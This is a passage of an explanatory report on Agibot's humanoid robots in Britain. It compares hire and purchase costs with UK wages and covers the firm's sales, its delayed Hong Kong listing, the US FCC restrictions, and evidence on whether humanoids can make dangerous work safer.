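| Robot | Listed price | In pounds | Days of hire for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 Neo | $25,600 | £19,200 | 10 |
| X2, American dealer | $29,999 | £22,600 | 11 |
| X2 Basic, German dealer | €30,300 | £26,300 | 13 |
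| X2 Ultra | $49,999 | £37,600 | 19 |
| A3, lowest price | $45,000 | £33,800 | 17 |
| A3, middle price | $69,995 | £52,600 | 26 |
| A3, highest price | $110,000 | £82,700 | 41 |

In Germany, an X2 Basic costs €1,000 (about £870) a month in instalments, which is less than half the price of one day's hire in Britain. The instalment customer has to commit to a long contract and run the robot, but the gap still suggests that most of the daily hire price covers staff, vans and the days when nobody has booked the robot.

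It also helps explain why a British partner would want to join the scheme. A hire firm that buys an X2 Neo for £19,200 would recover its money in about 20 bookings, assuming, for illustration, that it keeps half of each day's fee after paying for staff and transport. The main risk is that a better robot comes out before the firm gets those bookings.

### A day's hire against a day's wages

The National Living Wage, the legal minimum for workers aged 21 and over, has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. Eight hours at that rate cost £101.68, and the robot, at £1,999, costs 19.7 times as much. Employers also pay National Insurance, pension contributions and holiday pay, which bring the cost of a full-time worker to about £130 for each day worked. The robot costs about 15 times that amount.

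The robot may not work for all eight hours either. Agibot says the X2 Neo walks for about two hours on a charge, takes up to an hour and a half to recharge, and comes with one battery. Without a spare, it would walk for about five hours of an eight-hour day. Customers can avoid this by checking that the hire firm will bring several batteries.

If the hire price doesn't include an operator, the customer has to pay for one. An operator on the minimum wage would bring the day's bill to about £2,101. Someone who can steer a humanoid through a crowd would probably charge more. At £250 a day, which is also an assumed figure, the total would be £2,249.

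The operator hardly changes an exhibitor's decision, because visitors stop to look even if a person is steering the robot. Three days at a trade fair would cost £5,997 for the robot and £750 for the operator, or £6,747 in total. If the robot brought 300 extra people to the stand, that would be about £22 per extra visitor, which the exhibitor can compare with the cost of advertising or the value of a new sales contact.

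Hiring also suits this customer better than buying. A company that attends two three-day fairs a year would spend £11,994 annually on hire, so it would take nearly three years to spend as much as the lowest A3 price. Agibot says the A3 is designed to last up to three years, but that this is not a warranty. A purchased robot would be near the end of its designed life by then, and a humanoid that shakes hands might no longer attract visitors.

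An employer who wants to replace a worker would buy a robot rather than hire one by the day, so the fair comparison uses the purchase price. If a robot cost £33,800, the lowest price for an A3, and worked 232 days a year for three years, its purchase price would come to about £49 a day. The A3 couldn't do most manual jobs because its standard hands don't grip, but its price is a reasonable stand-in for the price of a robot that could.

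A robot's speed also affects its cost. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that researches China, cites an estimate by the founder of UBTech, another Chinese maker of humanoids, that they are only half as efficient as people in factories. A robot that takes two days to do one day's work costs twice as much for the same result. The next table shows the effect of changing the robot's speed and its need for an operator. It uses £130 a day for both the worker and the operator, and leaves out repairs, electricity, insurance and the cost of fitting the robot into the workplace.

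| Arrangement | Cost per working day | Cost of one person's daily output |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-wage worker | £130 | £130 |
| Robot alone, full human speed | £49 | £49 |
| Robot alone, half speed | £49 | £97 |
| Robot with its own operator, full speed | £179 | £179 |
| Robot with its own operator, half speed | £179 | £358 |
| Four robots sharing one operator, half speed | £81 per robot | £162 |

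A robot that works alone can be cheaper than a person even at half the speed, but one with a full-time operator is always more expensive, because the employer pays for the robot on top of a full day's wages. Even if Agibot gave the robot away, the employer would save nothing, because the operator would cost as much as the worker.

An employer might still accept the extra expense to keep a person out of a dangerous place, in which case the benefit is safety and wages are the wrong comparison. The results also depend on the purchase price. At £52,600, the middle price for an A3, a robot working alone at half speed would cost about £151 for one person's daily output, so it would no longer be cheaper than the worker.

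In October Agibot introduced a similar measure, a unit called the Worken, which the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) describes in *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026). Agibot multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by a ratio for the efficiency of their output, so hours when a person steers the robot don't count. If that ratio compares the robot with a person, a robot that works alone for eight hours at half human speed scores four. The measure would be useful to employers if Agibot published it for particular jobs.

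### Why high wages make Britain attractive

Humanoids are harder to justify in China, where wages are lower. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. The broker assumed that the robot must pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, two to three times the viable price.

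The same rule allows a much higher price in Britain. A full-time worker on the National Living Wage costs an employer about £30,300 a year, more than three times the Chinese figure, so the two-year limit would be about £60,500. Even a 500,000-yuan robot, at roughly £56,000, would fall below that. On price alone, a British employer could already afford a humanoid that fully replaced one worker, but nobody at the London event saw one that could do so.

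Agibot's executives describe the obstacle similarly. Zhan Kun, who runs the company's supply chain, said in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that manufacturing capacity was no longer the main bottleneck and that the industry needed to find more uses that make commercial sense. Peng Chen, a business development director at Agibot, said in *AgiBot Has Produced 15,000 Robots. What Comes Next?* that the whole industry was looking for places where robots could work autonomously and reliably. A network of British partners gives Agibot more people to look for such places, partly at the partners' expense.

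### Events first, factories later

William Shi runs the European business from an office in Milan. Gervasi interviewed him for the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in *Humanoid robots, the credibility game in Europe*. He called events and trade fairs the "two natural outlets" for the robots in Europe. Industrial work is to follow gradually, once the robots have the necessary certificates and customers trust them.

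This order makes sense given the costs above, because event organisers pay well for a robot that performs under supervision for a few hours, which Agibot can offer before it has solved autonomous handwork. Kotecha, at the distributor Scancom, plans to start with education, research and logistics instead. Logistics is the hardest of these to reach early, because a sorting warehouse needs a robot that can already do the job, while a university may be happy to buy one that can't and use it for research.

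Shi also told Gervasi that companies that meet Europe's demanding standards gain credibility around the world. A British or Italian customer is therefore worth more to Agibot than the hire fee, because the company can mention that customer when selling elsewhere. This would be a good reason to accept low profits in Europe for a few years, although the British hire prices don't look like an attempt to undercut competitors.

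The direct income is expected to be modest. Agibot expected total revenue of 4 billion yuan in 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot starts Hong Kong IPO process, Securities Times reports* (2026). Jiang forecast that 8% would come from European partners, The Star reported. That would be 320 million yuan, or about £36 million, for all of Europe and every kind of robot.

Even this may have been ambitious. The research firm IDC put Agibot's worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 8,600, according to *【ＡＩ】智元創新上半年人形機械人出貨量約佔全球市場35%，排行第一* (2026) from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. IDC also counted more than 19,000 humanoids shipped in China and gave Agibot over 45% of that market, or at least 8,550. If both sets of figures measure the same thing, Agibot shipped only about a hundred humanoids outside China in those six months, perhaps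 two hundred allowing for rounding.

By comparison, £36 million would buy about 1,500 robots at Agibot's average revenue per humanoid shipped. Agibot can also earn money in Europe from quadrupeds, cleaning robots and services, and it entered several European markets only in the spring. It would still have needed a far stronger second half to reach 8%.

### Sales, production and the delayed share listing

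Agibot's revenue came close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion for all of 2025, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. Unitree, its best-known Chinese rival, took nine months to reach 1.817 billion yuan and reported a net profit of 387 million yuan for that period. Agibot released no comparable profit figure, so it could be losing money on every robot despite its rapid growth.

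Estimates of Agibot's market share vary. Counterpoint Research estimates that Agibot sold about 9,700 robots in the first half of the year, or 43.1% of the world market, while IDC estimates about 8,600 robots and 35%. The firms also differ on the size of the market, which would be about 22,500 humanoids based on Counterpoint's figures and nearly 25,000 based on IDC's. Both rank Agibot first. Omdia also ranked it first for 2025, with 5,168 robots and a 39% share.

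Agibot had built 10,000 robots by late March, 15,000 by 28 June and more than 20,000 by the end of September. These totals count every robot that has left the factory since 2023, including those in storage, in laboratories and in Agibot's own training centres. The company built about 5,000 robots in each of the last two quarters, so output has levelled off after a steep rise.

In July, Agibot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots during 2026. It had shipped 9,700 humanoids by the end of June and built only about 5,000 more robots by the end of September, so it would need an extraordinary final quarter to meet that forecast. The forecast may have included simpler products such as robot dogs, but if it covered only humanoids, it was far too high.

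Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market* that Agibot was targeting a valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, with Citic, CICC and Morgan Stanley as the sponsoring banks. Investors thought trading could begin as early as August. Two days after the report, Agibot confirmed to Caixin that it planned to list in Hong Kong.

Agibot has not listed in Hong Kong. In October, United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *宇樹科技前車之鑑…智元啟動新融資 推遲赴港IPO* that the company was raising money privately instead. Under Hong Kong's rules, a company that completes a new funding round after applying to list must normally wait 120 days before its shares can trade. The report says the delay may be deliberate, because a private round would fix a high valuation before the stock market could set a lower one. Agibot did not confirm this.

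A source then told Global Times on 1 December that Agibot had raised several billion yuan at a valuation above 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion (*China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding*, 2026). If the round closed around that date and the exchange grants no exemption, trading in its shares could not start before the end of March 2027. Outsiders also don't yet have the audited profits and losses or the customer breakdown that a prospectus would normally include.

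Chinese regulators have made European customers more useful to Agibot. According to United Daily News, the securities regulator reportedly told banks and investors in September that it would set a higher bar for humanoid makers that want to list, and look harder at whether their orders were real and likely to last. Sales to independent companies in Britain or Italy would be good evidence on both points, provided the robots reach paying users rather than remain in a distributor's stock.

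The hire business, Qingtian Zu, has its own investors and was valued at 7 billion yuan after a funding round in May, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing, whose figure Global Times repeats. An Agibot executive had forecast that robot hire in China would grow from 1 billion yuan in 2025 to 10 billion in 2026. Opening the service in more countries supports the case for investing in the hire business, as well as robot sales.

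### What the American restrictions change

Four weeks after the London conference, the United States closed its market to most new foreign-made humanoids. The American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List on 28 July. The category includes mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. Products on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, advertise or sell them there.

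The restriction applies only to new models, so Americans can keep the robots they own, and shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already authorised. The government cites dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that someone could use a connected robot to collect data or take control of it remotely.

The rule formally covers robots from every foreign country, but Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) makes clear that it is aimed at China. Reuters' sources expected many other foreign suppliers to receive exemptions. By late October, the exemptions listed in *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, included American companies and a South Korean one, but no Chinese maker of humanoids. Applicants have to disclose their ownership and suppliers and present a detailed plan for moving production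 to the United States, which would be hard for Agibot.

The London launch came before the restrictions, so they cannot explain it. In March, Agibot was still expanding in America and told BGR that its hire service there would open that month. But the restrictions do make Europe more important to Agibot from now on. The company replaces its models quickly. Humanoid.Guide dates the first showing of the A3 to February 2026, and the A3 Ultra followed in July. If Agibot cannot get new models authorised, its American range will soon be out of date. Reuters notes that the FCC can also withdraw existing authorisations.

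Europe is the most obvious wealthy market left outside Asia, but it can't replace America quickly. China accounts for nearly all of Agibot's humanoid shipments, according to IDC, so losing America hurts the company's future growth more than its present income. Its Chinese rivals face the same restriction and have the same reason to turn to Europe, which may bring British customers more competition and lower prices.

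### Demand and competitors in Britain

British factories had fewer robots per worker in 2023 than the world average, which the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, put at 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Germany had 429. A distributor could see Britain's low number as room for growth. It could equally mean that British manufacturers have smaller production runs, less money to invest or less interest in automation, and a humanoid would not change any of these.

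The government wants more companies to use robots. Its industrial strategy of June 2025 promised £40 million for a network of robotics adoption hubs. This could help Agibot's partners find customers, but it also helps sellers of robot arms and wheeled machines, which already do many factory jobs more cheaply than a humanoid could.

Agibot has a local competitor in Humanoid, a London company that presented a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body in September 2025 and a two-legged one that December. Humanoid has concentrated on industrial work and has tested its wheeled robot with the German manufacturer Siemens, so it competes mainly for the factory customers that Shi intends to approach later. Being British may also help it win over buyers who worry about where a Chinese robot sends its data.

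The strongest competition on price comes from China. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 humanoid at around €11,650 (roughly £10,100), which is barely half the price of an X2 Neo and about the same as five days of Agibot hire. Universities therefore have a much cheaper alternative to the X2. Agibot competes on service, offering local staff, spare parts and somebody to call, which matter more to an event organiser than to an engineering department.

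Agibot has not published figures for British demand. Its June release includes no count of orders, hires or deliveries in the country, and the only British site it mentions is the display in Milton Keynes, which was already open at the time of the conference. The sales figures the company announced in October are global.

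## Could humanoids take over dangerous jobs?

The A3 and X2 can't do the jobs in which British workers most often die, because those jobs involve heights, moving vehicles, heavy loads and wet ground. Robots already keep people out of danger at British nuclear sites, but those are four-legged robots with human operators. Agibot's best workplace results come from its wheeled G2 in a tablet factory, where the job is repetitive but not especially dangerous.

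### Where British workers get hurt

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2026), the workplace safety regulator, counted 126 worker deaths in accidents in Great Britain in the year to March 2026. Excluding the pandemic years, that is provisionally the lowest annual total on record. Construction had the most deaths, with 25, followed by agriculture, forestry and fishing, with 22. That sector employs far fewer people than construction, so its death rate was much higher, at 8.09 per 100,000 workers, compared with an average of 0.37 across all industries. Waste and recycling had the second-highest rate, at 5.47.

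Four causes account for 94 of the 126 deaths. *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe* (Nisbet, 2026) lists 31 from falls from height, 24 from moving vehicles, 21 from moving objects and 18 from structures or equipment that collapsed or overturned. Nisbet, a lawyer who advises companies on safety, stresses that these are old hazards with well-understood precautions. An employer worried about falls can put up a guardrail this week, so a robot has to be better than the guardrail.

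The workers most at risk are unlikely to buy a robot. According to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), about a third of the workers who died were self-employed, although the self-employed make up about 15% of the workforce. Workers aged 60 and over accounted for 32% of deaths but 12% of the workforce. A 65-year-old farmer who works alone probably won't spend £33,800, the lowest listed price for an A3, on a robot that can't cross a muddy yard.

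Non-fatal injuries follow a different pattern. FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate* (2026) gives the November estimate of 688,000 non-fatal injuries in a year, which led to 4.6 million lost working days. Farming again had the highest rate, 76% above the average. But hotels and restaurants came second, with 3,010 injuries per 100,000 workers, ahead of transport and construction, according to London Loves Business' *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Britain £24.6bn* (2026). Slips, trips and falls on the same level caused 29% of non-fatal injuries, and handling, lifting or carrying caused 18%. Violence and moving objects caused 11% each.

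Even a robot that only carried boxes across a flat floor could prevent some injuries. But the A3 can hold only 5 kg in each arm, and people seldom hurt their backs carrying loads that light.

HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number of deaths from workplace accidents. Many of today's asbestos deaths result from exposure before the 1980s, so robots can't prevent them, but a robot that sprays paint or cuts stone today could prevent an illness decades later. Painting doesn't require a humanoid, since factories already use robot arms for it.

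### A roof and a refuse lorry

Falls from height cause more than half of deaths in construction, and moving vehicles cause 48% of deaths in waste and recycling. Replacing a roof sheet and emptying household bins are ordinary jobs that expose workers to these hazards. The table compares what each job requires with what Agibot's robots offer.

| Need | Replacing a roof sheet | Emptying bins into a lorry | A3 and X2 |
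|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing and walking | Ladder or scaffold, then a slope that may be fragile | Kerbs, wet roads, gravel | A3: flat, dry, stable ground only. X2: steps up to 5 cm, slopes up to 10 degrees |
| Payload | Sheets and tools, often over 10 kg | Full bins weighing tens of kilograms | A3: 5 kg per arm. X2: 3 kg at best |
| Weatherproofing | Rain, wind and dust | Rain, dirt and cold | A3: no use on wet surfaces |
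| Dexterity | Screws, power tools, flexible seals | Handles, lids, jammed bags | A3: no motorised fingers as standard. X2: gripper or jointed hand costs extra |
| Awareness | Edges and weak spots | Vehicles from every direction | A3: camera for recognising people. X2 Ultra: LiDAR and depth camera |
| Falling over | Must not happen without a harness | Must get up before the lorry moves | A3 may topple when its battery is nearly flat |

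Neither robot meets the needs of either job. Weather alone would stop them on many British days, and Agibot's industrial model, the G2, wouldn't do much better. According to the blog post *What Agibot G2 actually does on a tablet production line*, the whole machine is rated IP42 and its arms IP50. IP42 covers dripping water but not heavy rain, and the zero in IP50 means the arms have no rated protection against water.

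A robot on a roof also creates a hazard. A 55 kg A3 that fell five metres would hit the ground at about 35 km/h and could kill somebody below. The builder would need guardrails, a harness for the robot and a closed-off area underneath. These measures would also make a human roofer much safer, so using a robot adds less protection than it first seems to.

The closest evidence on bin collection is the cart test described earlier, in which an X2 prototype succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts. At that rate, a robot emptying 1,000 bins in a shift (an illustrative figure) would need help 120 times, and whoever came to help would be standing in the road behind the lorry.

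The operator's position matters for the same reason. The operators in London stood near the robot, which is fine at a trade show, but on a street it would expose them to the same traffic as a refuse collector. A lorry with a mechanical arm lets the driver empty bins from the cab, so nobody has to stand in the road, although parked cars and narrow streets often obstruct the arm.

eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026) describes the A3 Ultra as a robot for commercial work. The robot can climb stairs, which would close some of these gaps, but climbing a ladder with a sheet of roofing under one arm is much harder because it needs its hands for both the ladder and the load.

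### Tablets in Nanchang

The most substantial record of Agibot robots at work comes from Longcheer's tablet computer factory in Nanchang, south-eastern China. There, the G2, a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels, takes a tablet from a conveyor, places it in a testing machine, removes it after the test and sorts it as sound or defective. In a release of 14 April, AGIBOT (2026) reported a rate of up to 310 tablets an hour, with each operation taking 19 to 20 seconds.

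One robot can't reach that rate, because at 19.5 seconds per operation it can complete at most about 185 an hour. Agibot broadcast an eight-hour shift from the factory that day, and CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) reports that four robots were on the line. If the count covers all four, each robot finished a task about every 50 seconds, so it probably spent much of the shift waiting for the next tablet or for a test to end.

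Agibot has also published two different success rates for the same installation, over 99% on its website and over 99.9% in the version of the release that AAP carried. At 3,000 tablets a shift, a 99% rate means 30 failures that somebody may have to sort out, compared with three at 99.9%.

A longer test in June produced a better figure. Over six days, AGIBOT (2026) counted more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean six or seven failed tasks. The line produced 17,625 tablets. The Shanghai Municipal Government says the test used eight robots and ran around the clock. However, Zhang (2026) reports in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that they worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. Six days of eleven hours make 66 hours, which fits Agibot's total, so the robots did not work overnight.

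Zhang's account for Yicai is the most useful because it includes what went wrong. Early in the broadcast, one robot lost communication with its testing machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Engineers from the two companies had already found and fixed about 60 problems since the robots started on a secondary line in December 2025, including sensor errors that caused robots to collide.

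Agibot advertises that it integrated the robots into the line within 36 hours. That figure can only cover the final installation, because the robots spent about three months on the secondary line before joining the main one in March. A British factory manager should plan for a similar period in addition to the installation.

Li Long, who runs the robotics business at Agibot's customer Longcheer, speaks more cautiously than Agibot. He told Yicai that the key problem left to solve is getting robots to match the pace of human workers while remaining very reliable. One broken robot can hold up a line where dozens of people work. Li also said that the robots' AI can't yet learn a new task from seeing it once, so algorithm engineers have to train it for every new use.

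Those remarks help explain why success in Nanchang is weak evidence that the robots could work on a building site. In the factory, the tablet arrives at the same height every time, the floor is flat and dry, and the testing machine determines whether the product is good. Engineers could fix each of the 60 problems once and benefit from the fix thousands of times a day. A roofer works on a different roof every week, so a robot roofer would face new problems faster than engineers could fix them, at least with today's training methods.

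Failures would also be more dangerous on a roof, where a robot could drop a sheet with people underneath, than in Nanchang, where a failure caused a two-minute delay. At a 99.99% success rate, a robot that made 500 separate movements near an edge each day would fail about once every 20 days.

In these releases, Agibot doesn't present the G2 as a way to take people out of dangerous jobs. It argues that ordinary automation remains very effective for fast, standardised work, and that its own robots suit places where tasks change more often. The Longcheer job is close to standardised work, so a harder test of this argument would be to change the product and layout several times in a month and publish how long the robots took to recover.

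### A night in a Shanghai shop

Agibot tried something less predictable in November. Six G2 robots worked a 24-hour shift in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district while the company broadcast it live. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) breaks down the 1,730 tasks they completed:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over items | 369 |
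| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Excluding greetings, which make up 39% of the total, the robots completed 1,047 tasks, or about seven per robot per hour. That is slow for a shop assistant, though there were presumably few customers overnight.

Four of the six robots passed. The cleaning robot came to a full rubbish bin on its route, left the shop and didn't come back. A full bin is one of the most ordinary problems in a shop, and a new employee would have emptied it or asked somebody what to do. The robot that looked after the shelves could not keep up with sales.

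Agibot made the test harder than a normal shift in some ways. *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), from the Hungarian site Qubit, reports that the company deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way and asked them to tell sugared cola from sugar-free. It adds that Agibot gave no figures for maintenance costs or for the number of people who kept the robots working. *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the broadcast showed delays and repeated attempts, that human staff were also working in the shop, and that Agibot didn't disclose how often operators stepped in.

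Nobody can work out how much labour the robots saved without knowing how many people supervised them. It would be impressive if one technician looked after all six for the day, but if six people had to watch them, the robots would have saved little, if any, labour.

Other companies simplify the shop for the robot instead. In April, the Chinese robot maker Galbot put a humanoid into a FamilyMart store in Beijing, but Yicai's *Embodied AI Firms Push Robots Into Manufacturing and Convenience Stores* notes that the store had been modified and carried fewer kinds of product than a normal branch. Such changes are sensible for a retailer, but a builder repairing an old roof has to work with the roof as it is.

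Shop work can also be dangerous, particularly at night, and violence causes as many non-fatal injuries in Britain as moving objects do. A robot on the night shift could keep a lone assistant away from a violent customer. Agibot's trial shows that this is closer to happening than robots doing roofing work, but if the shop still needs a person on hand to deal with the bins, that person is still at risk.

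### The robots already in dangerous places

Britain's best example of robots replacing people in dangerous work is Sellafield, a large nuclear site in Cumbria that its owners are cleaning up and taking apart. Workers there use Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, to inspect contaminated areas. The government page *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* explains that robots can stay in these areas much longer than people and reduce the protective equipment that workers use and throw away. They can also repeat an inspection consistently.

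The robot's jobs have gradually become more physical. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2026), a government announcement from February, describes a trial in which a quadruped took swabs to check for contamination, a task that front-line staff otherwise do themselves. The developers had first tried the equipment without radioactive material at the Joint European Torus, a fusion research site in Oxfordshire. At another nuclear site, Spot helped engineers assess a crane so they could start returning it to service. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority presented this as a way to keep its people away from harm.

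People still control these robots. In one trial, Sellafield Ltd had operators drive Spot on the nuclear site from a science park in Whitehaven, several miles away. For safety, this works as well as autonomy, because the operator is too far away to be exposed to the site's radiation.

In the earlier comparison of wages, a robot with a full-time operator always cost more than a worker. But in a contaminated area, a worker needs protective clothing and monitoring and can stay only for a limited time, so an hour of work costs much more than an hour's pay. A site like Sellafield can therefore justify a remotely controlled robot long before a warehouse can.

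Spot's success also weakens the usual case for humanoids, that robots need a human shape to use stairs, doors and passages built for people. In 2021, Will Newsom of the engineering company Createc told the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority that Spot was ideal for industrial places "designed for bipedal human exploration only". Createc was Boston Dynamics' partner for nuclear work and had a product to promote, but Sellafield's later use of Spot supports his claim. A low, four-legged robot can climb stairs and is less likely to topple than a tall, two-legged one.

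Some dangerous jobs call for a robot that isn't shaped like a person. In April 2026, Chinese media reported on a wall-climbing welding robot that holds on to the surface it is welding. A humanoid would need a ladder or platform to reach the same seam, which would bring back the risk of a fall that the climbing robot was meant to remove.

A human shape helps most when a job needs two hands at about chest height, uses tools or controls made for people, and takes place somewhere the owner can't rebuild. Closing a row of old hand valves in a contaminated plant is a good example. Stairs on the way to the valves would strengthen the case for legs over wheels. A quadruped with an arm could still do many such jobs, so the case for a humanoid depends on the work that requires two hands.

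### Do robots make work safer?

The best evidence comes from factory robots, mostly mechanical arms, and it is encouraging for factories. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) studied injury records from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011, about 445,000 yearly reports in total. With no record of which workplaces had robots, it estimated each area's exposure to them from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry used nationally.

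Such a comparison can mislead if robots go to places where work is becoming safer anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted American robot use from the growth of robot use in the same industries in nine European countries. Local events in the United States could hardly have influenced that growth. The researchers also checked whether injury rates were already falling in the late 1990s in the areas that later gained robots, and found no sign of it.

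Areas with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a drop of 16%. In manufacturing the drop was 28%. These are rates per worker, so they don't fall just because a factory employs fewer people. The actual increase in robots over the six years was only about a quarter of 1.34 per 1,000 workers, and Gihleb and colleagues estimate that it prevented 0.33 injuries per 100 workers.

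The result is much weaker for the dangers in Agibot's claim. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries serious enough to keep people off work. Their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 6% in these injuries, although they caution that employers may report them poorly. They also found no significant effect in farming or construction. The construction estimate is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm, probably because so few robots were used there.

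Chinese research is more optimistic about serious accidents. *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (Luo et al., VoxDev, 2025) compares cities between 2013 and 2019 and credits robots with roughly 70% of the fall in both workplace accidents and deaths. That share looks high for machines concentrated in car, electronics and electrical factories, and the effect of robots could be hard to separate from other safety improvements in the same cities. The pattern among individual workers is more convincing. Injuries fell most among older and less educated workers, and there was no significant change for service workers. The study classes construction as an industry with little exposure to robots, so builders can't learn much from it either.

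Warehouses are a better guide to what a humanoid might do, because people and mobile robots share the work there. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) linked robots to a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work, while minor ones, mostly sprains and strains, put them on lighter duties.

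The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the fall in severe injuries. The remaining workers repeated a smaller set of movements at a faster pace. Workers at some robotic warehouses reported that managers expected them to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Minor injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day, which is consistent with speed being part of the cause.

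With these percentages, a warehouse will have more injuries overall if it started with more than about one minor injury for every two severe ones. A 40% cut in broken bones may well be worth more sprains, but a manager who reports only the severe injuries will miss the extra minor injuries to other workers.

Critics of Amazon cite figures that seem to contradict the study. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes a serious injury rate of 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% higher than at the others. Much of the conflict may come from different definitions of "serious". Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020), which calculated rates from Amazon's internal records, counted injuries as serious if they led to job restrictions or time off. Burtch and colleagues classed injuries that led to job restrictions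 as minor, and minor injuries are the category that grew. The critics' figure also doesn't adjust for other differences between the warehouses, and the robotic ones may have been busier for reasons unrelated to the robots.

The studies found that factory robots reduced injuries overall but had no clear effect on injuries that kept people off work, while warehouse robots reduced injuries that kept people off work but increased other injuries. The most likely explanation is that the robots left people with different work. A welding robot takes over a whole operation, often behind a fence, whereas a warehouse robot brings shelves to a person, who then has to keep up with it.

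A humanoid that shares a job with a person would resemble the warehouse robot, so an employer who uses one to carry parts should watch how the pace of work changes for the person who fits those parts. The humanoid could also hit that person or fall on them. The early collisions at Longcheer involved a model that can't lose its footing.

### Do workers want to be replaced?

Amazon workers' accounts partly support the Agibot executive's remark that people in some jobs "want to be replaced". Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by warehouse staff. Those who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than working at an older site. Others complained of burnout or said they "zone out" because the work is repetitive.

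The workers who wrote these posts had kept their jobs. Their posts are good evidence that workers like being spared heavy lifting, but someone can want a robot to carry the boxes and still want to keep their job. A union could easily support robots doing dangerous tasks and oppose them replacing workers. People who post about work online may also be unusually happy or angry. A fair survey of British refuse collectors or roofers would ask separately whether they want a robot to do the dangerous task and whether they would give up the whole job.

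Robots can affect workers' pay and safety even when they fill vacant posts and take no current employee's job. Robot makers often say they are filling jobs nobody wants, but some jobs are hard to fill because they pay too little for the danger. An employer who can't find staff may have to raise wages or make the work safer. A cheap robot reduces that pressure, which helps the employer but not the people still doing similar work by hand.

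What happens to replaced workers seems to depend heavily on the country. Gihleb and colleagues cite earlier studies that found sizeable job and pay losses in the American and Chinese areas most exposed to robots, and others that found no significant effect on employment in Germany or across a group of 17 countries. German manufacturing workers who retrained were less likely to become unemployed if their industry used more robots. Young people entering the job market accounted for the shift from factories to services, so the people harmed may have been those who never got a factory job.

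Health effects also differed between the United States and Germany. In American areas with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, deaths from drugs and alcohol were 10.5% higher, and people reported 14.9% more days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues suspect that fear and pressure in the job market were responsible, though they found no significant effect on suicide. In Germany, more exposure to robots was associated with 5% less disability and no significant change in mental health. Robots can therefore make a factory safer while health in the surrounding town worsens, though retraining may prevent this.

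British roofers and farmers have less protection than German car workers. Many of these roofers and farmers are self-employed, so nobody owes them redundancy pay or retraining if a customer hires a robot instead. A self-employed person who owned the robot would be in a much better position, because they would still receive the income from the job.

### How soon?

Yao Maoqing, who runs Agibot's embodied AI business, expects humanoids to become generally useful in three to five years, around 2029 to 2031. He has an interest in sounding optimistic, but he also knows the problems in detail. He told Zhang that customers should be able to use a robot straight away, like a new car, and described this as a goal Agibot had not yet reached.

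The Swiss bank UBS is more cautious about sales. Its analyst Phyllis Wang thinks annual sales are unlikely to surge from millions to tens of millions before 2030, because the AI is immature, training data is scarce and regulation is undeveloped. Both forecasts could be right, since humanoids could be useful in many factories by 2030 even if sales fall far short of those numbers.

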